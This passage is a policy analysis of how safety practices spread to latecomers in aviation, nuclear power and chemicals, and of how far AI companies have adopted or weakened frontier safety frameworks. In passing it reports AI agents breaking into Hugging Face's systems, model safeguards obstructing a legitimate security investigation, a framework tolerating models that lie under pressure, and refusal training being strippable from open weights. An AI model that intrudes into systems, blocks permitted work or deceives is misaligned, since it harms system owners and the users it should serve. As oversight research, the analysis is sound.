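Indonesia faced both restrictions in 2007, after a series of crashes. The European Union readmitted the first few Indonesian airlines in 2009 and the last ones in 2018, and the FAA restored the country's rating in 2016. Indonesia's ICAO score rose from about 45% in 2014 to about 80% in 2017. But a latecomer that adopts the leaders' standards can also import their mistakes. In October 2018, a Lion Air jet crashed near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Poor maintenance contributed to the crash, but so did flawed flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, an aircraft the FAA had approved.

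The average score worldwide reached 69.8% in 2025, according to Aviación al Día. ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge* lists the weakest areas as fixing known safety problems, keeping enough qualified technical staff, and carrying out inspections. A state can pass an aviation law fairly quickly, partly by adapting another country's, but training inspectors takes years, and an airline can then hire them away for better pay. This is roughly what we would expect from the research on absorptive capacity.

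Accident rates are also much higher in some poorer regions. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted seven accidents among airlines registered in Africa in 2025, or 7.86 per million flights. Travel News' *Africa's air safety record improves* gives the world average as 1.32, so a flight by an African airline was about six times as likely to have an accident. The African rate was 12.13 in 2024, but much of the fall may be due to chance. The 2025 figures imply only about 890,000 flights, so one more accident would have raised the rate by more than a point. The five-year average of 9.37 is a better guide.

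Aircraft type is one possible cause besides weak oversight, since turboprops accounted for 71% of the accidents involving African operators. But Africa also has most of the accidents that IATA can't classify properly, often because it has too little information. IATA's director general, Willie Walsh, links this to states that don't meet their duty to investigate. If nobody works out why an aircraft left the runway, other airlines can't learn from the accident.

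China has a remarkable safety record in both civil aviation and nuclear power, much better than many people would have predicted. In an interview with Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that funds his research, Ding notes that people usually associate good safety records with democratic institutions and a free press, neither of which China has. When the FAA was trying to help India improve aviation safety, it pointed to China as a model.

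One of the main obstacles in China was that aviation staff feared being punished if they reported a mistake. The United States gives legal and professional protection to pilots and technicians who report problems. China seems to have reached an equally rigorous standard by punishing people who fail to report, though Ding bases this on early interviews. Gerschenkron's late industrialisers found similar substitutes.

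### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. A valve had stuck open in the same way eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the crew recovered in time, but the lesson had not reached the crew in Pennsylvania. Later that year, American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to pass on such lessons and check one another's plants.

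INPO sends a team of experienced people, some on loan from other power companies, to watch a plant's staff at work for about two weeks. The team discusses its findings with the managers, and INPO gives the plant a grade. It keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the chief executives of the other companies, who can embarrass a colleague with a bad one. The companies' mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

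Ding thinks this arrangement works partly because it is secretive. He told Schmidt Sciences that a badly run plant will be more willing to submit its data if only its peers will see them, and that private shaming seems to work better than public shaming in the industries he has studied. Outsiders might reasonably distrust the secrecy, and Ding concedes that it makes these associations hard to study.

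INPO could rely on more than embarrassment, because the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could close a plant. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO has twice given the NRC its own assessment of a member, and that in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown. They cite Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in detail and judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Every American nuclear operator joined INPO, so nobody can check his judgment by comparing members with non-members. The NRC also tightened its own rules after 1979, so INPO can't be credited with all of the reduction in risk.

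After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, operators from East and West founded a worldwide version, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in 1989. WANO sends similar teams across borders and reviews new plants before they start up. The pre-startup reviews are especially useful to latecomers, because a crew can learn from people with years of experience before its own reactor poses a danger.

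But a company can belong to WANO and still run a very vulnerable plant. Tokyo Electric Power was a member when a tsunami overwhelmed its Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011. WANO's reviews had concentrated on how well people ran a plant, and had paid much less attention to whether its design could withstand a flood. Japan's national regulator should have dealt with the design risk, but it was weak and close to the industry.

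### How the United Arab Emirates started late

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body for nuclear matters, publishes a guide for countries that want their first nuclear power plant. The guide, called the Milestones approach and first published in 2007, lists 19 infrastructure issues, including laws, a regulator, trained staff, funding, the electricity grid, security, emergency planning and radioactive waste. The country works on all 19 in each of three phases.

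| Phase | What the country does | Milestone at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Studies what nuclear power would demand of it | Ready to make an informed commitment |
| 2 | Passes laws, sets up a regulator and prepares a site | Ready to invite bids or negotiate a contract |
| 3 | Builds the plant and trains its staff | Ready to commission and operate the plant |

The IAEA expects a country to take ten to fifteen years to develop its first nuclear power plant. Countries can invite an IAEA team to look for gaps in their preparations, but they don't have to follow the agency's guide.

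The United Arab Emirates published its nuclear policy in April 2008. In autumn 2009 it created a regulator, and a few months later it ordered four reactors from a South Korean consortium for Barakah. It had almost no nuclear specialists, so it hired them from abroad. The regulator's first head, William Travers, had been the most senior career official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The operating company recruited experienced foreigners and sent Emiratis abroad to train, many of them to South Korea.

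The Emirati government wanted the first reactor at Barakah to start in 2017. Workers finished building it in 2018, but the operating company postponed loading the fuel so that its staff could finish preparing and get the regulator's approval. The regulator issued the licence in February 2020, and the reactor started that August. Part of the delay came from South Korea, where the reactor used as Barakah's model started late because its builders had to replace cables whose test certificates had been forged. But a finished reactor earns nothing until it starts, so the delay is still fairly good evidence that the Emirates had done more than copy the outward form of a regulator.

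Cohen and Levinthal's doubts about hiring expertise mattered less in the Emirates, where foreign experts had more than ten years to train local colleagues before the first reactor started. The country could also afford to pay the foreign experts, and it bought a complete reactor design from a supplier that wanted the plant to succeed. Many countries on the IAEA's list of possible newcomers have far less money, and an AI company that trains its own model has no supplier to teach it how to run the model safely.

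### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried peer pressure without backing from a regulator. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the industry's main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a safety programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

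According to King and Lenox, the programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, on matters such as preventing pollution, handling emergencies and dealing with customers. The codes specified what sort of programmes companies should run but not how much pollution they should cut. A company could in principle satisfy part of the pollution code by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress each year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

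King and Lenox published their test of Responsible Care in 2000. They used the toxic emissions reports that American law requires from larger plants to follow 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business. Between 130 and 160 firms belonged to the programme in any one year, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

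Members were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began, and they then improved more slowly than non-members relative to their lines of business. The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period, and its rate of improvement rose after 1990. But members kept improving at about the same pace as before, so the acceleration came from firms outside the programme.

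King and Lenox also ran a stricter test, comparing each firm with its own earlier record, and found no significant effect in either direction. This test can detect an effect only in firms that joined or left after 1990, so it can't settle whether the programme harmed the founding members' performance. It does give some evidence that late joiners did not noticeably change their behaviour after joining. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier in the early years. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about whether Responsible Care slowed its members' improvement and more confident that it didn't speed it up.

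In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox questions the programme because joining it costs little and nobody enforces the rules. A dirty company may have particular reason to join, because membership makes it look like everyone else and lets it say after an accident that it was following the industry's accepted practices. King and Lenox call this a smoke screen, and note that it works only while outsiders can't easily see what a company is doing.

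Responsible Care does seem to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to the others after a major crisis in the industry, and that this spillover shrank once the industry had set up a body to regulate itself. It isn't clear how much of this protection came from members improving their safety. As King and Lenox point out, a trade association can protect a shared reputation by influencing what people think, without solving the problem that worries them.

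The programme may have done more to reduce accidents than to reduce pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. Careful companies might be more likely to join, which would make the programme look more effective than it was. To correct for this, the study used differences in regulatory pressure over pollution, which affected whether firms joined, and assumed that this pressure had no other effect on accidents. It estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. That figure is too high if the pressure also made managers more careful in general. Matching members with similar non-members gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

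Even the smaller figure is a benefit, and the difference has a plausible explanation. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Even a manager who cared only about profit would therefore have had some reason to follow the safety code.

King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation needs "informed outsiders" who can inspect members and punish them. The trade association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, adopted half of this idea. From 2005 it required outside certification of members' headquarters and plants, and members also had to give it performance data to publish, according to Quality Digest. Two later studies compared members with non-members between 1996 and 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no significant effect of certification on accidents at 1,136 facilities (*The effects of third party certification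 on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*). Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants (*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*).

Serious accidents are rare, so the accident study could have missed a modest improvement. Still, certification might achieve little, because certifiers check that a company has a suitable management system, and a company can have an excellent system on paper and continue to pollute. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities now undergo outside audits and that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017. Without figures for non-members, we can't tell whether the programme contributed to that decline.

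### Where AI differs

Latecomers took safety practices most seriously when somebody could deny them something they wanted. Indonesian airlines wanted to fly to Europe, and the company at Barakah couldn't start its reactor without a licence. Responsible Care could withhold only membership, and it never did. Patient teaching also mattered, especially for Russian weapons scientists and Emirati reactor operators. A shared reputation seems to have helped less reliably. Ding's working hypothesis is that industry associations try hard to improve their weakest members when one company's accident hurts all of them, as with airline crashes. Chemical companies were also in that position, but many still seem to have left the effort to others.

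A licence has a further advantage when a practice spreads slowly, because the follower can't use the dangerous capability until its precautions are ready. The unguarded period is therefore zero, even if the practice takes ten years to arrive. The Emirates took twelve years to go from a policy document to a working reactor, and the delay did no harm because no reactor was running in the meantime. In most countries, an AI developer needs no such licence and can release a model as soon as it finishes training. Because capability lags in AI are also short, followers have little time for apprenticeships.

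AI companies also risk more than American nuclear operators did when they share their problems with one another. King and Lenox note that government regulation reduced competition between the nuclear operators, so a power company that admitted a fault to INPO was unlikely to lose customers to the company that heard about it. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a detailed safety test can reveal an unreleased model's capabilities. The engineers who wanted to share complex weapon locks had a similar difficulty, because it was hard to explain the locks without discussing the weapons themselves.

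In Ding's cases, governments owned the nuclear weapons, so two governments could agree on what their scientists would discuss. Private companies own most advanced AI, and their home governments may employ nobody able to inspect a model. ICAO has struggled with a milder form of this problem for decades because its weaker member states can't keep enough inspectors. But an airliner must at least land at an airport, where an inspector can examine it, while an open-weight model can reach another country as a download.

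INPO, WANO and Responsible Care all began after disasters the public could see. Ding told Schmidt Sciences that severe loss of life has historically been the main tipping point for new safety arrangements, and AI has had no accident on the scale of Chernobyl or Bhopal. If a catastrophe did happen, its cause might be hard to establish. Crash investigators usually have wreckage and a flight recorder, but someone who got help with a weapon from a model on a private computer might leave no record of it.

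Less dramatic failures are also hard to count. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law required both members and non-members to report their emissions, and they warned that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI developers publish no equivalent figures, so nobody can yet run the same test on the companies that signed the Seoul commitments.

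## How far have companies outside China adopted the leaders' practices?

One promise that companies made in Seoul, and that outsiders can check, was to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. Most signatories outside China did so or came close. Fewer have gone on to test their models thoroughly, and the leading companies have since loosened some of the rules that the others were copying.

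### The rush before Paris

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected and dated every public version of these frameworks. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published their first between 3 and 11 February 2025, though xAI's was a draft. Nvidia followed on 17 February. Among the later entrants, only Naver and Magic had published well before the summit deadline, in June and July 2024. Because six companies published within the same nine days, the summit probably influenced their timing more than their own testing did.

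Other signatories missed the deadline altogether. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve companies with a framework and six signatories without one: Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and three Chinese companies. IBM and Samsung Electronics, which also signed, appear in neither group. Zhu's collection, which runs to July 2026, contains the same twelve companies, so apparently no signatory has published a first framework since Nvidia.

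Five of the twelve (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia) had not issued a second version by then either. AI models changed a great deal in those seventeen months, so the lack of an update may be a sign that a company isn't using its framework, although a good rule doesn't need constant revision.

### What the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company looks for risks, how it decides which risks are too large, what it does to reduce them, and who in the company is responsible. The researchers scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary), with 25% for a partial treatment and 50% for a moderate one. A framework scored higher for saying the company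 "will" do something than for saying it "may consider" it. They then combined the scores, giving more weight to the criteria they thought more important.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Reducing risks | Finding risks | Analysing risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
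| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Best of all twelve combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

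The last row shows a hypothetical company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve had written on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. Scores are low partly because the researchers used a demanding standard based on decades of practice in older industries, so the differences between companies are more informative than the absolute scores.

A late entrant can write a framework that compares well with a leader's. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, scored higher than Google DeepMind on SaferAI's criteria. The study discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which may well have raised its score. Even so, G42's example suggests that a latecomer can write a good framework quickly by asking specialists for help. Cohere, which scored lowest, deliberately left nuclear weapons, radiological weapons and models that copy themselves out of its framework, arguing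 that research on these threats is still immature.

The gap between the median and the best available provisions is widest for governance, at 55 percentage points, and narrowest for risk analysis, at 22. The medians hardly differ, so typical companies are about equally weak in every area, but they have much more to borrow in governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because other industries worked out long ago how to organise governance, whereas methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI are still being developed.

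Only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in detail, and seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, which checks that staff follow the framework. Lack of skill is a poor explanation, because neither practice requires biologists or skilled red-teamers. Executives may be reluctant to give someone the power to obstruct a launch, or may not have seen the need. In risk analysis, by contrast, late entrants have little to copy. Every company scored below 25% on saying how much risk it would accept, so a late entrant that is vague about this is no worse than the leaders.

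These scores measure promises, and a company can do less or more than it promised. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a report on its tests, even though it had committed to sharing results. Google DeepMind, by contrast, lost marks for cautious phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary" and scored one point below Meta, but it is well ahead of Meta in assessments that also count research and test reports.

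### Grades for what companies do

One of those broader assessments is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for caution in AI development. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas and evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

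| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Winter 2025 grade | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.88 | D- | D | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D- | D |
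| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not included | F | F |

Meta rose from sixth place in the Winter 2025 edition to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Mistral entered the index in last place. The risk assessment column is the most useful here because it covers tests that companies ran on their flagship models rather than their promises. The three leaders have the same grade in that column, Meta is a full grade lower, and the rest have published little for the reviewers to judge.

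The institute admits that it often can't tell whether a company does little or just discloses little. It also leaves out the protection of model weights, because companies rarely disclose what they spend on it. One of its ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, which Mistral, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. xAI had answered before, so some of its fall may be due to missing evidence. Another indicator is whether the company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, which measures agreement with a political position more than safety work. The institute also added two indicators, on serious incidents and on military use, so the Winter and Summer grades are not strictly comparable.

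These flaws are too small to explain the whole gap. The six areas count equally, so if Mistral had earned Anthropic's B+ for information sharing instead of a D-, its overall score would have risen by about 0.4, to just under 0.8, which is still a D-. Skipping the survey may have lowered its grades in other areas too, but Mistral could have published test results without answering the survey.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of the reviewers are known for their serious concerns about advanced AI. They may mark every company harshly, which would lower all the scores but wouldn't obviously explain why Meta's score rose while xAI's fell.

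### Meta

Meta has gone the furthest of the three in adopting the leaders' practices. It published its first framework on 3 February 2025 and replaced it with a fuller one on 7 April 2026. Zhu counts 57 new commitments in the second version.

Meta has also applied its rules to a model, Muse Spark. Its tests could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would help someone produce or release a chemical or biological weapon, so Meta rated it "high risk" in that area. It then judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. Meta would probably have avoided the initial high rating if it were testing only for show.

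Meta also tried hard to draw out the model's abilities. Testers gave it up to 30 attempts at each task in one cyberattack test, and for some other tests they used a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Outside firms, including Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio, took part in the testing. Meta was more careful about the timing of this outside testing than OpenAI, one of the leaders. The firms finished before Meta gave its own staff broad access to the model, whereas OpenAI completed outside testing of GPT-5.5 only after broad internal use.

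It is harder to tell whether Meta tests competently. Its framework gives no figures for when a model becomes too dangerous in chemistry or biology, and it describes no audit. But as of June 2026, none of the nine companies, including the leaders, had reported that independent experts had checked the quality of its dangerous-capability tests, so outsiders couldn't confirm the fourth step, competence, for any of them.

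### xAI

xAI has produced more versions of its framework than anyone except Anthropic. It issued two drafts in February 2025, a final version that August, and revisions on 30 December 2025 and 30 June 2026. The drafts set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The August version removed them, a month after the release of Grok 4, whose results in cyberattack tests were above the draft's limits.

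The August framework set some numerical limits, but they were not very demanding. xAI would accept a model that gave dishonest answers in just under half of the cases in MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The framework also said that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks a test reveals, but not who decides whether they do. The June 2026 version drops even the MASK limit and says instead that xAI will determine whether each risk is acceptable.

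xAI did publish test results for Grok 4.1, covering biology, chemistry, cyberattack and deception. So it has reached the third step, doing, but only in part. The report assigns no level of risk, covers no tests of whether the model could speed up AI research, and names no outside testers. The institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

The reviewers used the August 2025 framework, although xAI had replaced it in December. This seems to have made little difference, because Zhu found nine significant changes between the two versions, only one of which weakened a commitment. The June 2026 revision, which came too late for the index, weakened 24 commitments and strengthened 10. xAI published no explanation for any of its revisions.

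### Mistral

By 3 June 2026, nearly sixteen months after the deadline, Mistral still had no framework. The Future of Life Institute found no published dangerous-capability tests for Mistral's flagship model, Mistral Large 3, no outside testing before release, and no programme that pays people to report flaws. It also found that the company's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI. Mistral remains on the second step, announcing, and has not kept its main promise.

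Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers of open models. It argued that businesses that download its models can add the safety controls they need, and that open models are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone.

This defence of openness is fair, and it answers some of the index's criteria. A bank that uses Mistral's model may know best which controls it needs, but someone who wants to misuse the model won't add any. A company that releases open weights can still test the model before publishing them and describe how it would decide not to publish. Mistral's models may be too weak to pose the dangers that frameworks cover, but no one can be sure without tests.

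### The leaders loosen their own rules

Pausing may be the most expensive thing a framework can require, since a company that stops training or delays a launch may lose customers to its rivals. Reviewers for the index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. The table shows some of the changes Zhu and the index describe.

| Company | Earlier rule | Later rule | Date of change |
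|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safeguards did not depend on what rivals did | It may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones | April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Rivals' models played no part in the decision to release | It may consider how much risk a model adds to what rivals' models already pose | September 2025 |
| Anthropic | It would pause training until its security matched the model's abilities | It will delay only while it believes it has a significant lead over rivals | February 2026 |
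| Meta | It would not release a model that it rated "high risk" | It may release the model if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate | April 2026 |

Some of these changes are more serious than others. Meta's new rule doesn't depend on what competitors do, and it requires strong evidence that the safeguards can withstand attack. OpenAI says it would relax its safeguards only if this did not increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that it would announce the change and keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

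Anthropic's change is the most striking because it had written the first framework, and the promise to stop was central to it. The company said it wanted promises that were difficult but achievable for a single developer, alongside a list of what the whole industry ought to do. This approach has some merit, because a less careful company may take the place of a careful one that pauses alone, and a promise that nobody expects the company to keep offers little protection. Anthropic also added duties, such as publishing a risk report every three to six months and hiring an outside reviewer about once a year to check that it follows its own procedures.

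Still, the pledge to pause was the part of the framework that would have applied when competition was fiercest, and the new version largely drops that commitment under those conditions. One of the index's reviewers judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". By June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed having the option of a pause, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support one. But none offered to go first, and all three wanted their main competitors, including those in China, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

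### Changes that readers would miss

Companies usually explain a new framework in a blog post or a list of changes. Zhu examined whether a reader who relied on that explanation would learn what had changed. The study traced individual commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. It counted a change as material if it affected, for example, what the company tests, when it tests, how firmly it commits itself or what happens after a bad result. For the eight revisions that came with an explanation, it then calculated

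share not properly disclosed = (unmentioned changes + vaguely mentioned changes) ÷ all material changes

which comes to (118 + 134) ÷ 392, or 64%. If we count only the changes that the explanation did not mention at all, the figure is 30%.

Weakened commitments went unnoticed more often than strengthened ones (70% against 52%). In September 2025, for instance, Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capability. One definition had referred to AI progress speeding up to about twice its earlier rate, and the new version dropped the number. OpenAI removed a commitment to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing, leaving only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation. It did not mention this in its twelve-item list of changes. Microsoft said it was "adjusting" how often it would discuss improvements to its framework, without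 saying that it had doubled the interval from six months to twelve.

Zhu also reports that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The share falls to 48% if we include the 173 entirely new commitments. Zhu counts a change as a weakening even if it also strengthens the commitment in another way. Overall, the frameworks have become longer and in some ways more thorough, but many of their older commitments have become weaker.

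Zhu used language models made by Anthropic, one of the companies under study, for much of the classification, and no other person classified the changes independently. The models' classifications often differed from Zhu's on whether a company had announced a change clearly or only vaguely, which makes the 64% less certain. The classifications matched much better on which changes were weakenings. Zhu doesn't claim that companies hid changes on purpose. Staff who are proud of a new commitment may be more likely to write about it.

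Anthropic has shown that better disclosure is possible by publishing a marked-up copy of most revisions, with every change visible. It did not do this for version 3.0, which contained its largest set of changes.

### Copying a model that keeps changing

Companies that adopt a safety standard from the leaders may also follow them if they later relax it. Naver is a possible example. In 2024 it said that it aimed to evaluate its AI systems every three months, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. Anthropic had a similar rule, which called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in a measure of computing power or six months of other improvements. It dropped this rule in February 2026 and promised regular risk reports instead. In July 2026 Naver replaced its own rule with criteria based on how and where people use a system. Naver may have had its own reasons for the change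 rather than copying Anthropic.

Something similar may be happening with tests. The most direct way to find out whether a model helps people do harm is a controlled trial in which some participants use the model and others don't. Anthropic ran such trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for its successor, Opus 4.7, and none of the nine companies reported one for the flagship model the index assessed. A late entrant that compares itself with the newest reports will find no such trial to imitate.

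The practice lag is also misleading when the leader's standards change. A follower measured against the leader's current practice can catch up without improving if the leader lowers its standards. Fixed criteria avoid this problem, and SaferAI intends to keep its own unchanged for that reason. However, its published scores are for Anthropic's framework before the February 2026 revision, so Anthropic's 34% doesn't apply to the version a new company would now find if it wanted an example to follow.

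The clauses about competitors could even allow followers to weaken the leaders' practices. Under OpenAI's current rules, a follower that released a highly dangerous model without good safeguards could give OpenAI grounds to relax its own safeguards.

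## How far have Chinese developers adopted them?

Many of the followers close enough to the leaders to have that effect are Chinese. Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba all publish capable open-weight models, which makes China the largest test of whether safety practices spread. Chinese developers rarely publish safety results, and by July 2026 none had published a safety framework. But in August 2026 one Chinese developer temporarily withheld a model's weights because the model had become good at hacking.

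### How often Chinese developers publish safety results

In *Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier* (October 2026), SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, counted the published safety results for 857 models that nine companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies were Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), 31 of the releases had a published safety result, and only nine (1.1%) had one by launch day. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases.

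A result counted only if it was specific and belonged to a particular version of a model. *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026) lists the subjects that qualified: harmful answers, attempts to get around a model's restrictions, privacy, refusals and dangerous capabilities. A general promise to test models carefully did not qualify, which probably explains the 13 releases that fall between the 31 and the 813.

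The results for sixteen models came only after release, a median of 42 days later and at most 349. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so results that come after its release are too late to prevent a dangerous one. Even among the nine documents available at launch, only four covered how the model behaves, and only three reported tests of whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

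Counting all 857 releases, about 95 per company, makes the percentages look worse than they should. Developers usually publish a model in several sizes and versions, and may test only the most capable one. Suppose a company publishes a model in six sizes, each in three versions, and thoroughly tests only the strongest. It would have results for one of its 18 releases, or 5.6%, even though it tested the one that mattered most. The count also goes back to 2021, when most models were too weak to help much with an attack.

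The age of the models doesn't explain much, though. SemiAnalysis looked separately at reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering and are mostly recent. It found no published results for 93% of them, compared with 94.9% of all releases.

Companies may also have tested models in private. They must have done some testing, because Chinese law requires it before a chatbot is released to the public, but those tests mostly cover other risks.

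SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese companies, so there is no comparable percentage for American or European ones. Google and Meta have probably also released many models since 2021 without safety results of their own, if small and specialised models are included. In the Future of Life Institute's index, which does compare countries, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek did badly, but so did xAI and Mistral. Many late entrants, Chinese or not, therefore rarely publish safety results, though the index can't show whether Chinese companies are worse than others at the same stage.

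### Z.ai delays a release

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company would publish the weights about two weeks later, after finishing its security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. Until then, only launch partners could use the model. Z.ai also reserved the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users through a "trusted access" programme. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying open weights.

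Z.ai published the test results that had worried it. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find security flaws in code and confirm that they are real. That was just above the 83.8% that Z.ai reported for Anthropic's Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 was weaker than Mythos 5 at turning flaws into working attacks. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5, and completed 130 attack-development tasks in a six-hour trial, compared with 247 for Mythos 5.

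The previous model, GLM-5.2, had scored only 24.4% on ExploitBench. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws but did not intend such a large jump in its ability to exploit them. The company would have missed this if it had tested only the skill it was trying to improve. This illustrates why developers need dangerous-capability evaluations, and Z.ai seems to have run one that affected its plans.

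Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict their best hacking models to registered organisations, but they have not set a date for publishing the weights. Z.ai meant its restriction to be temporary, and by October anyone could download GLM-5.3, as EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported. Z.ai had said that it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training comes with the download, and users can remove it. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

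The two weeks may still have helped. Z.ai reported that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the core of the Linux operating system. Partners with early access could start fixing such flaws before attackers had the same tool, although many repairs take longer than two weeks.

Z.ai also argued that small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software need strong tools, but that companies such as Anthropic give theirs to only a few. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had just run into this problem. After OpenAI agents broke into its systems in July, it used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the safeguards on American models hindered the investigation.

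ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* had described three ways China might handle a model as capable as Mythos. The developer might release it, the authorities might restrict it to ministries at first and trusted companies later, or nobody outside might ever see it. Z.ai combined the first two, with a short period of limited access before a release to everyone.

### Promises, a framework and a new department

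In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed safety commitments. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and be more open about what their models can do. Unlike the Seoul signatories, they did not promise to publish thresholds beyond which they would refuse to release a model. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) covered corporate safety commitments and the launch of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

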